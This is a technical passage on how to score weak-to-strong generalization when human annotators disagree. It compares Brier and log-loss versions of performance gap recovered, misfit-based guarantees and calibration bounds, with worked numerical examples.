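PGR = [(w − p)² − (q − p)²] / [(w − p)² − (c − p)²]

Suppose p = 0.6, the supervisor gives 0.9 and the ceiling gives 0.6. The denominator is then 0.3² = 0.09. The table compares four students and repeats the calculation for log loss.

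| Student's probability of "yes" | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Brier PGR | Log-loss PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (reports the split) | 60% | 0.240 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 (reproduces) | 60% | 0.330 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 (sharpens) | 60% | 0.392 | −0.69 | −2.78 |
| 0.2 (overrides) | 40% | 0.400 | −0.78 | −0.23 |

PGR based on accuracy is undefined here, because the supervisor and the ceiling both have an expected accuracy of 60%. The Brier version still separates the first three students. However, the Brier score and log loss rank sharpening to 0.99 and overriding to 0.2 in opposite orders, because log loss penalizes near-certainty much more heavily. Researchers should choose between the two rules before seeing any results.

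The score for a whole test set should be the sum of the numerators over the contested items divided by the sum of the denominators, so that one item with a tiny gap can't dominate. The score doesn't require an exact value of p for every item. If n randomly chosen annotators label an item and their share of "yes" labels replaces p, the expected squared distance rises by p(1 − p)/n for all three models, and this increase cancels too. Scoring the contested items therefore takes far fewer labels than finding them, but it should use new labels rather than the ones used to find them.

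The ceiling can be a poor reference point because it has usually trained on hard gold labels, which encourage confidence. Wu and colleagues found that training on majority labels moved a model further from the human split. If the ceiling in the example gave 0.95 instead of 0.6, its squared distance would be 0.1225, worse than the supervisor's 0.09. The gap would be negative, and the student that reports the split perfectly would get a PGR of about −2.8. One solution is to train a second ceiling on label distributions. Another, which needs no extra training, is to use a perfect report, c = p, as the reference point. PGR then becomes the share of the supervisor's avoidable Brier loss that the student removes.

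### When the label distribution is the wrong target

Matching the annotators does not count as success when they share a mistake. Suppose only 40% of them know that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, so p = 0.4 for "true". The supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.7, and the student gives 0.99, which is closer to the correct answer. Scored against the annotators, with a report of exactly p as the reference, the student's PGR is about −2.9, while a student that lowers its estimate to 0.4 gets 1. Items like this should be scored against an expert's answer, using the same Brier formula with p set to 1 or 0.

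Each contested item therefore needs a target before scoring, chosen according to why people disagree about the item and what the output is for. If the target is an organisation's convention, the labels should come from people who apply it. Items for which nobody can establish the cause of disagreement are better reported as a separate group than included in this score.

Slips also distort the target, though less. If one label in ten is a coin flip, a real split of 80 to 20 will look like 77 to 23. A student that correctly reports 80% would then get a slightly worse score. Removing labels that annotators withdraw on a second look reduces this error.

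### A second pool of annotators

Scoring a student against one pool of annotators can reward it for predicting that pool in particular. To check for this, researchers can keep the three models fixed and replace only the labels. The photographs that annotators saw at two sizes suggest how much the labelling process can affect the result even when the items stay the same.

In the example with p = 0.6, suppose that only 30% of a second pool would say "yes". With a perfect report as the reference in both cases, the scores change like this:

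| Student's probability of "yes" | PGR, first pool (p = 0.6) | PGR, second pool (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.69 | −0.32 |
| 0.2 | −0.78 | 0.97 |

The student that overrides goes from last place to first. Neither pool is mistaken, so the report should give both scores and describe the annotators in each pool. An average of the two scores would describe a population that may not exist. If the student will serve one of the groups, it should be judged by that group's score.

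Some of the change in the score will come from chance. Randomly splitting the first pool in half and scoring against each half gives a baseline, and only a larger change is evidence that the pools differ. Scores on the clear items should hardly change. If they change much, the items were less clear than the first pool made them seem, or the second pool understood the instructions differently.

### Counting what the student did

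PGR doesn't show which way a student moved. With p = 0.6 and a weak label of 0.9, a student that copies the label gets a Brier PGR of 0, and so does one that overrides it with 0.3, because both are 0.3 away from the split. A simple count tells them apart. For each item, compare the student's probability with the weak label and record that the student

- **reproduces** the label if the two are within 0.05 of each other,
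- **sharpens** it if the student is more confident in the same answer,
- **softens** it if the student is less confident in the same answer, or
- **overrides** it if the student favours the other answer.

The margin of 0.05 is arbitrary, but without some margin, a move from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as overriding. Softening, such as reporting 0.6 when the supervisor gives 0.9, needs its own category because it is often the right thing to do. If the student can abstain, the scoring needs a fifth category.

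These counts require no gold labels, though they are easier to interpret alongside the targets. Overriding 30 of 200 contested weak labels could be excellent if the supervisor got those items wrong, but a serious fault if they are questions of taste. Repeating the count over several training runs also helps. If a student overrides a label in one run and reproduces it in the next, its answer to that item probably varies by chance.

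*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a related check in ordinary distillation, where a student learns from another model's outputs. It groups items by the teacher's confidence and calculates the student's average confidence in each group. A student that reproduces its teacher has matching averages, and one that sharpens has higher ones. But the averages can match even when the student overrides its supervisor on individual items. If the supervisor gives 0.7 to each of two items and the student gives them 0.4 and 1.0, the student's average is still 0.7, so the item-by-item count is safer for contested items.

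### Does disagreement with the supervisor predict improvement?

All the scores so far need human labels, which may not exist for the tasks weak-to-strong training is ultimately meant for. One possible substitute is the misfit, the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

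The proof is geometric. It treats each model as a point and defines the squared distance between two points as the average squared difference between the models' outputs. The student can reach only some points, and these form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Training picks the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the true answers are also reachable, so is every point on the line from the student to the true answers.

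Now consider the angle at the student between the line to the truth and the line to the supervisor. If it were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, and training would already have taken that step. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras' theorem

(supervisor to truth)² ≥ (student to truth)² + (student to supervisor)²

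The last term is the misfit. The supervisor can be any model, but the student must train with squared loss, find the closest reachable point, and be able to represent the truth exactly. The student's reachable points must also form a convex set, which they do when training changes only a final linear layer but generally don't when it changes the whole network.

The proof does not require the true values to be 0 or 1. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, define the target as the probability p that an input has the label 1, which can also be the label distribution. The theorem then concerns the improvement in Brier score, because p(1 − p) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In this sense it still holds when some items are contested. But it concerns only the average over all inputs, so scores on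 the contested items can get worse while the average improves.

For example, suppose there are only two items, equally common, and the student can only produce outputs where the second is 0.6 times the first. The true values are 1 and 0.6, so the student can produce them.

| | Clear item (p = 1) | Contested item (p = 0.6) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
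| Student | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.092 |

The student's outputs are as close to the supervisor's as it can get. The misfit between them is 0.033, which is exactly how much the average error falls. But the supervisor's output matched the split on the contested item perfectly and the student's does not, which the theorem does not rule out.

### When the student can't represent the truth

In practice, the most important condition is that the student can represent the truth. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to cross-entropy, using a training loss that reverses the usual roles of student and supervisor, and tested it with GPT-2 models on four language datasets. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, as the theory predicts. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, when it should have been no larger. A major reason was that even students trained on gold labels had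 a substantial loss, so they could not represent the truth. When the researchers measured loss against the best strong model's predictions instead of the gold labels, the gain and misfit were much closer. They also note that the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how badly the misfit can mislead in such cases. They construct two situations that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish, because the inputs, supervisors and students are the same and only the unknown truth differs. One supervisor's misfit with its student is 1 in both situations, but the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first and 3 lower in the second.

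The same ambiguity can arise on a contested item without any special construction. If the supervisor gives 0.9 and the student 0.6, the misfit is 0.09 however the population splits. The student has improved on its supervisor by 0.09 if the split is 60 to 40, but has done worse by the same amount if it is 90 to 10. The misfit doesn't determine which population the labels should come from, and a strong model may well be unable to represent how one group of annotators votes.

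Labelling conventions also make a low misfit hard to interpret. In Li and Cai's analysis, a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent. A simple convention is easy to represent, so the student will tend to keep it and the misfit will be small. A low misfit on contested items could therefore mean either that the supervisor matched the population's split or that the student learned the supervisor's convention.

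Xu and colleagues removed the requirements that the set of reachable points be convex and contain the truth, but the guaranteed gain is then the misfit minus a correction. The correction is zero if the student matches a particular average of the supervisors that could have produced that student. Averaging several weak supervisors can approximate this. In their experiments, students trained on such averages had a lower loss than students trained on a single supervisor.

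They also conclude that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors, because a student's entropy counts against it in the bound. This is poor advice for contested items. If people split 60 to 40, sharpening a prediction from 0.6 to 0.99 nearly eliminates the entropy but makes the expected log loss much worse. The correction term depends partly on the student's distance from the truth, so it can grow as the entropy falls.

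One of their recommended losses, reverse cross-entropy, has a similar effect. For a weak label w and a student's probability q, it is

−q ln w − (1 − q) ln(1 − w)

This is a straight line in q. Whenever w is above 0.5, even at 0.51, the loss is lowest at q = 1. Xu and colleagues present this insensitivity to the supervisor's confidence as an advantage, and it helps when a hesitant supervisor is right about a clear item. For one pair of Qwen models on HH-RLHF, mixing reverse and ordinary cross-entropy raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.9%. But a weak label of 0.51 may be the best available description of an evenly split item, and reverse cross-entropy still pushes the student toward q = 1.

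The misfit still takes little computation, so it is worth testing. Researchers with human labels for a sample of contested items can measure the misfit and the Brier gain for several students on those items and on clear ones. If the two measures rise and fall together only on clear items, the misfit shouldn't influence decisions about contested ones. Li and Cai suggest that the sample can be fairly small when the only decision is how to weight a few supervisors. The number of labels needed then depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on the student's size.

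### Calibration in weak-to-strong training

If the supervisor's confidence is reliable, does the student's confidence stay reliable too? Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that for yes-or-no tasks the two models' calibration errors can differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, a measure of how much they disagree. A student that imitates its supervisor almost perfectly will therefore have almost the same calibration error. Otherwise the bound is loose. If the supervisor gives 0.60 and the student 0.67 on every item, d is about 0.01, and the calibration errors could still differ by about 10 percentage points.

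Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict which of two replies is less harmful. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisors got bigger, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. Training for longer brought both accuracy and calibration closer to the supervisor's, so the students became better calibrated but less accurate. The largest GPT-2 student eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of about 91%. Someone who picks a stopping point by accuracy may therefore get a student more overconfident than its supervisor.

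Good calibration is a weak requirement for contested items. Suppose a student gives "yes" a probability of 80% on two equally large groups of items. Everyone says "yes" to the first group, and people split 60 to 40 on the second. Overall, 80% of the labels are "yes", so the student is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish clear items from contested ones. The Brier score would reveal the error, because the student's squared distance from the label distribution is 0.04 in both groups.

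Calibration measured against majority-vote gold labels is misleading. If a hundred people vote on each item in the second group, "yes" will win nearly every time, and a student will look well calibrated only if it is almost certain of "yes". Calibration on contested items should therefore use individual annotators' labels, with a separate result for each pool.
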